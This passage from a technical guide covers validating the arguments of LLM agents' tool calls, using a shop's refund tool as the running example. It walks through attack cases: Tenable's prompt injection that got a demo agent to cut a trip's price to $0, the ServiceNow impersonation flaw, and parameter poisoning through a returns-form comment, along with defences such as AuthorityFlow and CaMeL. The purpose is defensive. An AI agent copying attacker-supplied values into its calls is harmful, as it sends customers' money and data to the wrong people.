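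None of the four calls in the table should list every order when the customers' agent makes them. The handler can require a non-empty name and leave the full list to a separate staff tool. A customer could still give someone else's name, so the handler also has to check whose orders the customer may see.

### Values that are too large or too long

Public reports of agent failures are easier to find for excess than for negative numbers or null, for which most of the evidence comes from ordinary web applications. This may be due more to news coverage than to how often each failure occurs, since a negative entry in a ledger attracts little attention.

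BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* describes a customer who seemingly crashed the chain's voice AI by ordering 18,000 cups of water. Cyber Daily's *Taco Bell weighs up AI rollback as drive-through ordering delivers mixed results* (2025) reports that he did it to make a human take over. Neither report establishes that the system was an LLM agent, but the lack of a quantity limit would have the same effect in one. McDonald's had withdrawn its drive-through AI a year earlier after mistakes that included adding hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets to an order. Taco Bell says its system has successfully processed two million orders, so absurd quantities are rare, but a maximum per item is easy to add.

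A more expensive case involved Lobstar Wilde, an agent that Nick Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given its own cryptocurrency wallet. The agent used to send small gifts to strangers who asked for money online. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, says it bought about $300 worth of tokens for one of these gifts and then sent everything in the wallet, 52 million tokens that he values at about $450,000. ForkLog quotes a post of 22 February 2026 in which the agent put the sum at a quarter of a million.

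Pash rules out prompt injection. A crash had erased the agent's record of tokens it already owned, so when it checked the balance after the purchase, it mistook the whole amount for what it had just bought. A fixed maximum per gift would have stopped the transfer, but a check that the transfer did not exceed the balance would have passed, because the two were equal.

The crash began when a tool call in the conversation contained a name longer than the model provider's limit of 200 characters. The provider enforced the limit as intended, but the application had no way to recover from text that exceeded it. Because the application sent the conversation again with each request, every later request failed too, and the owner had to start a new session.

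In the shop, an email address may be too long for its database column. Depending on its settings, the database may reject the address or cut off the end. If it cuts one character from an address that ends in ".com", the receipt goes to a ".co" address at a different domain. The handler should reject overlong text before it reaches the database. PortSwigger suggests that testers find out whether a limit exists and what happens when an input reaches it.

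### Precision and rounding

An amount can be in range and still have too many decimal places. A refund of 0.005 dollars is above zero and below 42. Suppose the handler rounds it up to one cent for the payment but adds the original half cent to its running total of refunds. After 8,400 such calls, the running total reaches 42 dollars, but the customer has received 84.

Few customers would go to that trouble by hand, but a script could do it. MITRE mentions in passing that attackers can use rounding errors to steal money where financial code uses floating-point numbers.

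A different rounding problem affects honest customers. Most decimal fractions have no exact floating-point form, so a program that adds 0.1 and 0.2 gets 0.30000000000000004. If a customer returns a 30-cent order in two parts, for 10 cents and then 20, the running total slightly exceeds 0.3 and the handler refuses the second refund. Using whole cents, as in the `amount_cents` parameter suggested earlier, avoids both problems. Python's `Decimal` type avoids only the second, so the handler still has to reject fractions of a cent.

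Rounding can also hide a boundary error. Hamburg and Roman describe a bank that charges 1 per cent of each trade, with a minimum of 1 euro. The minimum stops applying above 100 euros, but the rounded fee is 1 euro at both 100.00 and 100.01. Tests at those values would not reveal a limit wrongly set at 101. A test at 100.50 would, because the correct fee there is 1.01 euros.

### Many small refunds

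A limit on each refund does not limit the total. If the shop allows at most 100 dollars per refund, thirty refunds can add up to 3,000 dollars, and each one passes the check. *Exploiting business logic error vulnerabilities*, a guide from Intigriti, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, describes a simpler case in which a refund system checks whether an order exists but not whether it has already been refunded.

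This can happen even when the customer is honest. If the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the model receives an error and may call the tool again. The shop therefore needs a running total for each order, and probably another for each customer and day.

The handler must check and update that total in one step. If the application runs two calls from the same response at once, both may find that the shop has refunded nothing yet. MITRE notes that even the repaired version of its bank account doesn't protect against simultaneous access to the balance. A single database statement does:

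```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refunded = refunded + 42
WHERE id = 1187 AND refunded + 42 <= total;
```

The handler pays only if this statement changed a row, and reverses the change if the payment fails. The column must start at 0. If it starts as NULL, the sum is NULL, the comparison evaluates to unknown, and the shop refuses every refund.

A series of calls can also make a condition false after the handler has checked it. PortSwigger gives the example of a shop with a 10 per cent discount on orders over 1,000 dollars. A customer adds items until the discount applies and then removes the ones he doesn't want. Each quantity is in range, so `update_order` would accept all the changes. The shop has to recalculate the discount after each change to the order.

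### Boundary inputs for the refund tool

The table below applies these ideas to `issue_refund`. Order 1187 cost 42 dollars, each row starts with no earlier refunds, and any argument that the row doesn't mention is correct. A developer can turn each row into a test.

| Input | Required result | Flaw it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| `amount`: 0.01 | Refund | Minimum set too high |
| `amount`: 0 | Reject | No minimum, or zero treated as "no amount given" |
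| `amount`: -50 | Reject | Check covers only the maximum |
| `amount`: 42 | Refund | `<` in place of `<=` |
| `amount`: 42.01 | Reject | Maximum missing or set too high |
| `amount`: 0.005 | Reject | Handler rounds after the check |
| `amount`: 1e400 | Reject | Parser turns a huge number into infinity |
| `amount` missing | Reject and ask the customer | Default fills in the full price |
| `amount`: `null` | Reject and ask the customer | Handler converts null to zero or the full price |
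| `email`: `""` | Reject | Handler checks that the field exists but not its content |
| `email`: `"null"` | Reject | Placeholder text passes as an address |
| `order_id`: `null` | Reject | Lookup drops its filter |
| `order_id`: 10,000 digits | Reject before the lookup | No maximum length |
| 42 dollars, twice in a row | Refund once | Handler ignores earlier refunds |
| 42 dollars, two calls at once | Refund once | Check and update are separate steps |
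| 100 dollars on each of 30 larger orders | Stop at the customer's daily limit | Limit applies only to single calls |

After a rejection, the test should also confirm that the provider received no payment request and that the running total hasn't changed, because an error message doesn't prove either.

A developer who asks a language model to write these tests should check that they include the boundary cases. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) measured how many of the relevant boundary values appeared in unit tests written by language models. The tests covered about 93 per cent of the boolean values but only 38.8 per cent of the empty ones, 34.8 per cent of the nulls and 23.8 per cent of the negative numbers. The study tested ordinary functions, not agent tools. Its explanation is that models do well when they can infer a value directly from the source code. A handler without a minimum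 has no zero or negative number in its code for the model to infer from, so the developer should give the model the table of required results along with the handler.

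## Valid values that the speaker has no right to set

Suppose the refund handler now rejects every negative, missing and excessive amount. Ben logs in to his own account and writes "refund 42 dollars for order 1187 to ben@example.com". The order exists, the amount is in range and the address is Ben's, but Ana placed the order. The handler needs the identity of the logged-in user to refuse this refund.

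### Another customer's order number

*Authentication* establishes who a user is, and *authorisation* determines what that user may do. Ben has authenticated properly, but the shop never checked whether he may refund this order. MITRE's *CWE-639* covers systems in which one user can reach another user's record by changing the *key* that identifies it, such as an order number. Developers also call this weakness insecure direct object reference (IDOR) or broken object level authorisation (BOLA), terms whose meanings overlap but are not identical.

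In MITRE's example, a web page lists only the logged-in customer's invoices, and the customer picks one to view. The program converts the invoice number to an integer and looks it up with a parameterised query, which protects it against SQL injection and values of the wrong type. However, it never checks that the invoice belongs to the customer, so anyone who sends another customer's invoice number can see that invoice. On a website, the attacker has to bypass the list to do this, which takes some effort, but a chat has no list, so the user only has to type the number.

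MITRE suggests that the program check the user's rights at every access to a record, keep the key out of the user's control or detect tampering, and make keys hard to guess. A long random order number would stop Ben from working through the orders one by one, but the greater risk to the shop is that order numbers also appear in forwarded emails and on packing slips, and a copied number works just as well as a guessed one.

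### The confused deputy

Ben can't refund Ana's order himself, but the shop's agent can, because its handler has to serve every customer and so has permission to refund any order. A program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them is a *confused deputy*.

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler on a shared computer. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept statistics and where the company's billing file was stored. One user gave the name of the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

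Hardy argues against making the compiler check the file name, because the directory held other sensitive files, more could follow, and some users might have good reason to write there. He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. He prefers *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

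The shop can get close to this with ordinary code. Its agent could list the customer's own orders as A, B and C, and the refund tool could accept only those letters. The session stores which order number each letter stands for. Ben can then ask for A or B, but no letter stands for order 1187.

MITRE's *CWE-441* describes the confused deputy more generally as a program that forwards a request without preserving who originally made it. When the shop asks its payment provider for a refund, the provider receives the shop's request with no information about Ben. MITRE also notes that most attacks, including SQL injection, arguably involve a confused deputy, since the vulnerable program already has the rights that the attacker wants to use. The term is therefore useful for explaining the problem but too broad to locate a fault in the code. In practice, the shop has to keep the requester's identity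 with the call until the handler has compared it with the record.

### A trip for 0 dollars

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes an agent that the security firm built to see what could go wrong with Copilot Studio, which lets employees build agents without writing code. The agent worked for a fictional travel company and could create, read and update reservations in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing documents and lists. The researchers filled the reservation list with invented customers and card numbers. According to Ynet's *Free flights, leaking credit card data*, the agent had strict rules to verify customers' identities before it disclosed or changed anything.

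The researchers gave the agent an action called "get item", which takes one reservation ID, because they expected it to limit each customer to one reservation at a time. When they asked for several reservations, the agent ran the action several times and put all the results in one message. A request for reservations 23 to 25 returned the card details for each, and Tenable says this took no trickery.

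The agent also had an "update item" action so that customers could change their travel dates or the number of guests, but the same permission covered the price field. The researchers used a prompt injection to get the agent to lower the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

The identity rule failed because it relied on the model alone to enforce it. The SharePoint action received an ID and returned the record without checking who was asking. The rule would have been weak even if the model had always obeyed it, because the model has to verify customers by comparing what they type with what is on file, and an impostor may know a name or a booking date.

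Rejecting zero, a classic boundary value, would not fix the flaw that allowed the free trip. If the handler required a price above zero, the next customer could ask for a price of 1 dollar. With a minimum of 500 dollars, anyone could have the trip at half price. No range of allowed prices solves this, because only one price is correct and the company has no reason to take it from the customer. The update tool should have no `price` parameter, and the handler should calculate the price from the company's own list whenever the booking changes.

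Tenable similarly recommends limiting write access to specific fields, even if a company has to split its data to do so. Tenable designed the agent in its demonstration, so the result is good evidence that such a configuration fails but doesn't show how many real agents share it. The mistake is easy to make because the model fills a tool's inputs by default. Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents* lists two ways to fill each input, "Dynamically fill with AI", which is the default, and "Custom value", which the builder has to choose to stop the model from filling it. An older Microsoft page, *Use actions with custom copilots (preview)*, says that such a value can be fixed text, an existing variable or a formula.

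### An email address in place of a login

A handler that checks an order against the customer's identity must be able to trust that identity. ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use for internal support requests, had a flaw that made an email address sufficient proof of identity. According to ServiceNow's description in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

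AppOmni, the security firm that found the flaw, traced it to how ServiceNow's chatbot identifies people who message it from outside services such as Slack. New connections for AI agents matched each sender to a ServiceNow account using the sender's email address and a secret that identified the outside service. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, and the connections asked for no password or second factor, so anyone with the secret could impersonate any user whose email address they knew. AI agents on the platform then acted with that user's rights, and one of them could create records in any table.

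That agent asked for confirmation before it created a record, and the question went to a preset web address where the impostor couldn't see it. But the agent accepted an answer from anyone who could write in the user's name, so the impostor could approve the change without reading the question. In the shop, too, a confirmation doesn't prove that Ana gave it.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the secrets and removing the powerful agent. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. AppOmni considers these changes a fix for one instance of the problem and advises companies to require a second factor whenever they link an outside account.

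Unlike in the shop's case, the email address arrived in the technical data around the message, not in a tool call written by a model. ServiceNow filed the flaw under execution with unnecessary privileges rather than CWE-639. But the same mistake is easy to make with a tool argument. If the shop's refund tool had a `customer_email` parameter and the handler refunded any order that belonged to that address, Ben could get Ana's refund by typing her address. The address can identify the account a message is about, but many people know it, so it can't prove that Ana sent the message.

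### Server-bound parameters

The most reliable way to keep the model from choosing a value is to leave the value out of the tool. A *server-bound parameter* is one that the application supplies from the login session and that the model cannot set. In the shop, the customer's identity belongs in this group, and so does the address for the refund. The tool that the model sees then has only two parameters, `order_id` and `amount`. The handler receives the model's arguments and the session separately:

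```python
def issue_refund(args, session):
    order = db.fetch_one(
        "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s AND customer_id = %s",
        (args.order_id, session.customer_id))
    if order is None:
        raise ToolError("no such order on this account")
    check_amount(args.amount, order)

    email = db.fetch_value(
        "SELECT email FROM customers WHERE id = %s",
        (session.customer_id,))
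    pay_refund(order, args.amount, email)
```

The model wrote everything in `args`, and the application's login code wrote everything in `session`, which no text in the conversation can change. The functions `check_amount` and `pay_refund` stand for the range checks and the running total from the previous section.

If Ben asks for a refund on order 1187, the query looks for an order with that number that belongs to Ben, and finds nothing. This second condition is a *per-record ownership check*. It has to run for each record on each call, because Ben's right to one order doesn't give him a right to another. In Tenable's test, the same condition would have made every request for another customer's reservation fail, however many times the agent repeated the action.

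The error message is the same whether order 1187 belongs to someone else or doesn't exist, because two different messages would let Ben find out which order numbers are real. The model may retry after the error, which is harmless here because every retry carries the same customer ID.

A small slip can undo the binding. Some applications combine the model's arguments with the session's values in one dictionary before they call the handler:

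```python
# The model's value wins
values = {"customer_id": session.customer_id, **arguments}

# The session's value wins
values = {**arguments, "customer_id": session.customer_id}
```

When a Python dictionary receives the same key twice, the later value replaces the earlier one. In the first version, a model that adds an undeclared `customer_id` to the call therefore overrides the customer ID from the login. A test for this takes a minute to write. It makes a call with another customer's ID, which should either fail or have no effect.

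Some frameworks have built-in support for binding tool inputs to the logged-in user. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* describes "authenticated parameters", which fill a tool input such as a user ID from the user's login token. The developer specifies which token field to use, and the server inserts that field's value into the database query.

Binding is harder when the tool runs on someone else's server. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) studied how MCP servers decide whose permissions apply to a call. Many receive the caller's identity only through a model, not in a protocol field that they could verify. Such a server may ask a user for permission once, then reuse the resulting access for later calls, whoever makes them. If Ana connects her account to such a server, another agent that can reach the server may also be able to act on her account.

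The alternative is to pass the user's identity through to the database. Oracle describes such a setup for its database tools, where the MCP server and the database connection both run in the context of the signed-in user. The database then returns only the rows that user may see. More commonly, all users share a single service account, so the database can't distinguish Ana from Ben and the handler has to do all the checking. The shop could start with checks in the handler and add database rules later, so that one forgotten condition in a query doesn't expose every order.

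All of this depends on the login. If the shop also answers customers by email, a sender's address is no better proof of identity than it was at ServiceNow. Before the agent gives out information or money by email, the shop can send the customer a link that requires a normal login and attach the resulting session to the conversation.

### Narrower tools

The refund tool still takes an amount from the model, so a customer who is entitled to 12 dollars for one broken mug could ask for the full 42 dollars of the order, and the range check would allow it. The shop can remove the amount from the call by offering `refund_item(order_id, item_id)` instead. The customer then says which item was broken, and the handler looks up what she paid for it. This also removes the confusion between dollars and cents.

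Customers never need to search by name, so their agent can have a tool called `list_my_orders` in place of the staff tool `search_orders(customer)` from the previous section. `list_my_orders` has no parameters, and its handler takes the customer's name from the session, so the agent can't pass an argument that returns someone else's orders.

The drawback of narrow tools is that the shop needs more of them. The model has to tell their descriptions apart, and an unusual request may fit none of them. For example, `refund_item` can't refund half the postage as a goodwill gesture when a parcel arrives late. A member of staff can still handle such a case with a broader tool. The session then has to establish that the caller works for the shop, and the handler should bind the customer from the support ticket so that the employee's agent doesn't access other accounts.

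### When the value has to come from the customer

Server-bound parameters can't cover every sensitive value, because some values aren't in the session or the database. If Ana has moved, only she knows her new delivery address. If the model could never supply an address, the agent couldn't handle one of the most common requests a shop receives. But a developer might conclude that accepting a free-text address again lets speakers set values they have no right to set.

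However, the shop can restrict address changes without knowing the correct address in advance. Ana may set a delivery address, but only for her own order and only until the parcel leaves the warehouse. The handler can check both conditions. For an expensive order, or if someone has just changed the account's password, it can also require a fresh login or send a notice to the old email address. The notice protects Ana if a thief uses her open browser, since the thief would pass the ownership check.

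The application can also require that the address come from Ana's message. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes a defence in which each security-critical parameter declares an allowed source. One setting requires that the exact value appear in the user's text, while others allow a value from the output of named tools. The first setting fits the delivery address well, because an address from a web page or an email would fail the check even if the order were Ana's.

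Applied to the shop, these rules give every value a source:

| Value | Who decides it | Where the handler gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | The login system | Session |
| Address for refund and receipt | The customer, in her account settings | Customer record |
| Order number | The customer, among her own orders | Argument, with an ownership check |
| Price | The shop | Price list |
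| Refund for an item | The shop | Price paid, from the order |
| New delivery address | The customer, before dispatch | Argument that appears in her own message |

### Values from outside content

In the cases so far, the wrong person typed the message, but a wrong value can also come from elsewhere when the right person is typing. Suppose the shop had kept the `email` parameter. Ana sent Ben a mug as a gift, and Ben returned it. In the comment box of the returns form, he wrote that refunds for this order now go to ben@example.com. When Ana asks the agent for her refund, it reads the record of the return, including the comment, and copies Ben's address into the call.

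This is *parameter poisoning*, in which outside content changes an argument of a call that the user wanted. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies how often it works and how to stop it. Many defences against prompt injection look for an action that the user didn't ask for, such as an unexpected email. Here Ana asked for a refund and the agent makes one, so checking the action alone doesn't reveal the attack.

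One benchmark has 144 paired cases covering banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Each case has a clean version and a version with content from an attacker, and the user's request is the same in both. The attacker can write text such as email bodies, reviews and notes on bank transfers, but can't change the user's request, the tools or protected records. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a call that runs. With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent's model and no defence, attacks succeeded in 134 of the 144 cases (93.06 per cent).

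### Two ways to follow a value to its source

Wang and colleagues propose a defence called AuthorityFlow, which uses a second language model to inspect each call before it runs. Applied to Ana's refund, it would work like this:

1. It divides what the agent has read into pieces by who can write them. The email field of Ana's account is one piece, with high authority, and Ben's comment is another, with low authority. It then decides from Ana's request which pieces may determine which facts, and it fixes these decisions before it looks at any argument.
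2. It traces each argument to the evidence behind it. The address ben@example.com leads to the comment.
3. It asks two separate questions about that evidence. The comment does support the address, since Ben wrote it there. But Ana's request gave the comment no authority over the refund address, so AuthorityFlow blocks the call.

The decisions depend on the request. If Ana had written "send it to the address Ben left in the returns form", the comment would have been an acceptable source. When an experiment replaced task-specific levels of trust with fixed ones, security hardly changed, but the agent completed only 59.72 per cent of harmless tasks, down from 82.64 per cent. Attacks succeeded in 62.50 per cent of cases without the question about authority and in 28.47 per cent without the question about support, so a trusted source is not enough if the value doesn't follow from it.

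CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) prevents the mixing earlier, by deriving the plan from the user's request alone before any outside content can affect it. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this design as separating privileged planning from quarantined processing of untrusted tool outputs. Software tracks where each value came from and applies a policy before a tool runs. For Ana's refund, the plan might be to look up the order, take the email address from the account and pay the refund. Ben's comment could pass through the quarantined part as text, but it couldn't rewrite the plan or replace the address.

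Both methods record provenance and act on it. AuthorityFlow lets the agent work freely and checks the arguments at the end, whereas CaMeL restricts how the agent works from the start.

### The price of protection

The study by Wang and colleagues compared the two on the same cases. *Benign utility* is the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. All figures are percentages:

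| Defence | Qwen3.6-27B: attacks that succeed | Qwen3.6-27B: benign utility | GPT-4o: attacks that succeed | GPT-4o: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06 | 90.28 | 57.64 | 81.94 |
| Spotlighting | 69.44 | 92.36 | 59.72 | 84.72 |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03 | 82.64 | 5.56 | 73.61 |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.69 | 43.75 | 2.08 | 39.58 |

Spotlighting, which marks outside content so that the model can recognise it, did little against parameter poisoning. CaMeL let through one attack on Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 13 for AuthorityFlow, but CaMeL completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks.

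At these rates, a shop with 1,000 harmless requests a day could expect to complete about 900 without a defence, 830 with AuthorityFlow and 440 with CaMeL. Staff would have to handle the rest. If the requests are for small refunds, paying staff to handle hundreds of extra cases would probably cost more than the occasional poisoned address. A bank that transfers large sums might well accept the extra work.

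Under attack, AuthorityFlow completed the user's original task in only 27.08 per cent of cases on Qwen3.6-27B, because it blocks a bad call without repairing it. Ana's money is safe from Ben, but she doesn't get her refund. Adding a step that proposes a corrected value and checks it again raised the share to 58.33 per cent.

Fan and colleagues measured CaMeL independently of that study, on a different benchmark and five other models. CaMeL's benign utility was 11.3 to 30.9 per cent, compared with 20.6 to 60.8 per cent for undefended agents. In both studies, CaMeL completed roughly half to two-thirds as many tasks as an undefended agent. Each team was comparing CaMeL with its own system, which is a reason for some caution, but the agreement between their results makes the size of the loss more credible.

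Fan and colleagues attribute much of the loss to rules that judge a whole call at once. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page's content has to determine the body of the email but must not affect the recipient. A rule for the entire call either blocks the email or allows text on the page to determine who receives it. Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content, and sets a minimum level of trust for each role. A value made from several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one, so outside text can't gain trust by passing through another tool.

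On the three strongest models tested, PACT blocked every attack and completed 38.1 to 46.4 per cent of harmless tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. For two weaker models, security is listed as 100 per cent in the results table but 96.3 per cent in the text, so the exact figure is uncertain. PACT doesn't cover harmful text inside a permitted body or a model that picks the wrong tool.

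### How far these results reach

The choice of models limits what a developer can learn from the AuthorityFlow figures. Wang and colleagues report full comparisons for two agent models. GPT-4o is old, and Qwen3.6-27B, though recent, is far smaller than the leading models. A stronger model might ignore Ben's comment without help, but Qwen3.6-27B was easier to poison than the older GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues also list Llama-3.3-70B as an agent model but report it only as the model that does the checking.

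The results depend a good deal on the checking model. With GPT-4o as the checker, attacks on the Qwen agent succeeded in 15.28 per cent of cases and benign utility fell to 75.69 per cent. With Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 24.31 and 62.50 per cent. The sample is also small. If attacks succeed in 9 per cent of 144 cases, the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 15 per cent. The study reports no attacks designed to fool AuthorityFlow itself and lists robustness against them as future work.

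A model that judges where a value came from can make mistakes. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested seven automatic judges of tool arguments and found that they tended to accept a value that appeared in the text they were given and to reject one that didn't, even if it was correct. In one test, all four judges rejected a vehicle ID that had come from an earlier tool result they could not see. When the researchers hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value visible, every judge they tested did no better than chance at telling correct values from wrong ones. PACT's automatic pipeline, which uses a model only for the ambiguous arguments, correctly identified the source of 77.4 per cent of values on 20 real MCP tools.

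Ordinary code can do part of this work more reliably. *ToolFence* (2026) labels arguments by source: "user" if the value appears word for word in the user's request, "tool" if the agent copied it from the output of a named tool, and "model" if the agent produced it. A text comparison is enough to assign the "user" label, and in the shop it would distinguish an address that Ana typed from one in Ben's comment.

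The comparison fails when the model has to change a value's form. If Ana writes "three" and the model correctly sends the number 3, "3" doesn't appear in her message, so the value is labeled "model". The shop shouldn't block her order for that. It can accept such values when a mistake is easy to undo, and otherwise show Ana the exact value for approval.

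## What each validation layer can and cannot establish

Ana's approval of an exact value comes late in the life of a tool call. Many developers rely mostly on a much earlier check, the schema, and reason that a call which fits its schema is safe to run. For that to be true, all of these statements would have to hold:

- The schema states every constraint.
- The provider enforces every keyword in the schema.
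- The value that passed the check is the value that runs.
- A valid value is a permitted one.

Some providers' documentation encourages this reasoning. In June 2026 Anthropic told developers that with strict mode there was "No need to validate and retry tool calls", and in August OpenAI wrote much the same about badly formatted responses. Google's *Structured outputs* advises always validating values in the application and preparing for output that fits the schema but is wrong. The two positions are compatible because strict mode controls the form of a call, while Google's warning is about its content.

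### How strict mode works

Without strict mode, the schema is only text that the model has read. With it, the provider also turns the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules that determines which texts count as a valid call. The model then writes the call one token at a time:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. The provider's software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar, and sets the probability of all others to zero.
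3. It scales the remaining probabilities up so that they add to one, and picks a token from them.

Suppose the call so far ends in `"quantity":` and the schema requires an integer. The model assigns a probability of 60 per cent to a quotation mark, which would begin the string "2", 30 per cent to the digit 2 and 10 per cent to the digit 3. The grammar excludes the quotation mark, so the digit 2 rises to 75 per cent and the digit 3 to 25. This guarantees the right type, but 2 is still three times as likely as 3, so strict mode has not helped the model choose the right number.

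A grammar can also hide a missing value. Once the model has begun a refund call, it has to supply an `order_id`. If the schema accepts any text, the model may write "unknown", which a handler can easily reject. But if the schema accepts only digits, the model has to write digits, and the result may be someone's order number. The model can avoid this by asking the customer before it starts the call. A developer can also allow `null` and have the handler treat it as a signal to ask the customer for the order number.

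Compiling a grammar takes time, and some schemas are too complex to compile. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* limits each request to 20 strict tools and 24 optional parameters, and suggests that developers with many tools reserve strict mode for the critical ones. A large agent may therefore run some tools without strict mode.

### Constraints that the schema leaves out

No schema can express the rule that a refund must not exceed what remains of the order's price. IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft of the core specification, explains that validation is quick and simple because it needs no input or output and no data from elsewhere in the same JSON document. A schema can therefore set a fixed maximum of 100 dollars, but it can't look up order 1187. It can't even require a start date to come before an end date, because that requires comparing two fields.

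Other constraints are easy to express but also easy to omit, because JSON Schema is permissive by default:

- An object may contain fields that the schema doesn't declare, unless the developer sets `additionalProperties` to `false`. An undeclared `customer_id` would pass.
- A declared field is optional unless it appears under `required`.
- `minimum` applies only to numbers. Without a `type`, a field with a minimum of 1 accepts the text "-42".

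OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock all require `additionalProperties: false` in strict mode, so the first default mainly affects other tools and the handler's own schema check.

The keyword `format`, which can declare that a text is an email address or a date, is less dependable still. JSON Schema's *release notes* (2019) call it problematic because support for it is optional and a schema's writer has never been able to ensure that a validator supports it. In the 2020-12 version of the standard (JSON Schema, 2022), validators must enforce `minimum` but by default treat `format` only as a note about the value. Python's `jsonschema` library, for example, ignores it unless the developer supplies a format checker. A developer can quickly test whether a validator enforces `format` by sending it "not an address" for an email field.

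### Keywords that the provider does not enforce

Each provider supports a different subset of JSON Schema. The table draws on OpenAI's documentation from August 2026 and on documentation from autumn 2026 for Anthropic, Google and Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies. The Bedrock page is AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*.

| Keyword | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini) | AWS (Bedrock) |
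|---|---|---|---|---|
| `minimum`, `maximum` | Supported | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| `pattern` | Supported | Simple patterns only | Not listed | Supported, with some exceptions |
| `format` | Nine formats, including email | Ten formats, including email | Date and time formats listed | Ten formats, including email |
| `minLength`, `maxLength` | Not listed | Unsupported | Not listed | Unsupported |

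On Anthropic's service and on Bedrock, strict mode therefore can't use `minimum` to block a refund of minus 50 dollars. Both return an error if the schema contains that keyword, which alerts the developer. For a short range, a list of allowed values can enforce the limits instead. Anthropic's flight-search example lists the whole numbers from 1 to 10 for the passenger count, and the shop could do the same for the quantity of mugs. Refunds in cents have too many possible values to list, but the handler can check the range in one line.

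These details change often, so an undated claim about them has little value. OpenAI's page lists `minimum`, `pattern` and `format` as unsupported for fine-tuned models, which may be why some older guides describe them as unsupported for all models. dottxt's *Provider Comparison*, which the company last verified in February 2026, lists `minLength` as supported by OpenAI. OpenAI's page omits `minLength` from its list of supported keywords but includes it among the extra restrictions on fine-tuned models, which suggests that other models support it.

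Google's documentation needs the most careful reading. *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for `minimum` and `maximum` in structured output, which applies to the model's final answer. Tool calls have their own settings. According to *Function calling with the Gemini API*, as of June 2026, the ANY and VALIDATED modes ensure that a call fits its schema. The page gives no such guarantee for AUTO, the default when an application declares only its own functions. Google Cloud's *Schema*, a reference from April 2026, also has fields for `pattern` and `minLength`, but their presence doesn't prove that the model's output obeys them.

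Sources also disagree about what Gemini does with a keyword it doesn't support. dottxt reports that Gemini silently ignores it. The August 2026 documentation of LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, says that an unknown keyword in a function declaration makes the whole request fail. Both may be right, since Google accepts schemas in more than one notation. A failed request is far better for developers than a silently ignored keyword.

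A library between the application and the provider can also drop a schema's limits without warning. A developer's post, joshualelon-com.pages.dev's *ai sdk google silently strips minitems maxitems*, describes a library whose Google adapter removed limits on list length before sending the schema, so limits set in the developer's code would not have reached the provider. The same library's Anthropic adapter passed the limits on, and those requests failed.

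Even supported schema keywords aren't always fully enforced. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of values from a list, so a model may return "Damaged Item" when the schema allows only "Damaged item". Bedrock accepts `default` but doesn't insert the default value, and the model treats it only as a hint. A response can also break the schema if the model refuses or reaches its token limit. Suppose the limit cuts off a call after `"amount_cents": 42`, when the model was about to write 4200. An ordinary parser rejects the incomplete JSON, but one that adds the missing bracket would produce a refund of 42 cents. The application should check why the response ended before it runs any tool call.

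### A check on one value and an action on another

Suppose the refund tool also has a `reason` parameter with a short list of allowed values. Anthropic advises developers to compare such values without regard to capitals, and a developer might do it like this:

```python
if reason.lower() not in {"damaged item", "wrong item"}:
    raise ToolError("unknown reason")
policy = policies.get(reason, default_policy)
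```

The check passes for "Damaged Item" because it tests a lower-case copy. The next line looks up the original text, which isn't in the dictionary of policies, so it uses the default policy. If the policy for damaged goods requires a photo and the default doesn't, the customer gets the refund without providing a photo.

The remedy is the same as for the refund limit stored as text, to convert the input once and use only the result:

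```python
class Reason(Enum):
    DAMAGED = "damaged item"
    WRONG = "wrong item"

reason = Reason(raw_reason.lower())  # fails for any other text
policy = policies[reason]
```

After the conversion, `reason` can only be one of two values, and later functions don't need to check it again if a type checker rejects code that passes them the raw text. The handler can do the same for a whole call by building one object from the arguments at the start, and the functions it calls can accept only that object.

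The conversion establishes that a value has the right form and that every later step reads it the same way, but not that the value is true. If the customer says the mug was damaged when it arrived intact, `Reason.DAMAGED` is still valid.

### Rules at a gateway

A value can fit the schema without being permitted. For example, Ben's request for a refund on Ana's order fits the schema with every provider. Later checks can account for who is calling and what has happened before.

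A gateway is a program that every tool call passes through on its way to the handler. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends one as a third layer, after strict mode and a schema check in the handler's code. Amazon's gateway for agents applies rules in Cedar, a policy language, and the rules can read a tool's arguments. In outline, a limit of 100 dollars per refund looks like this:

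```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when {
  context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 10000
};
```

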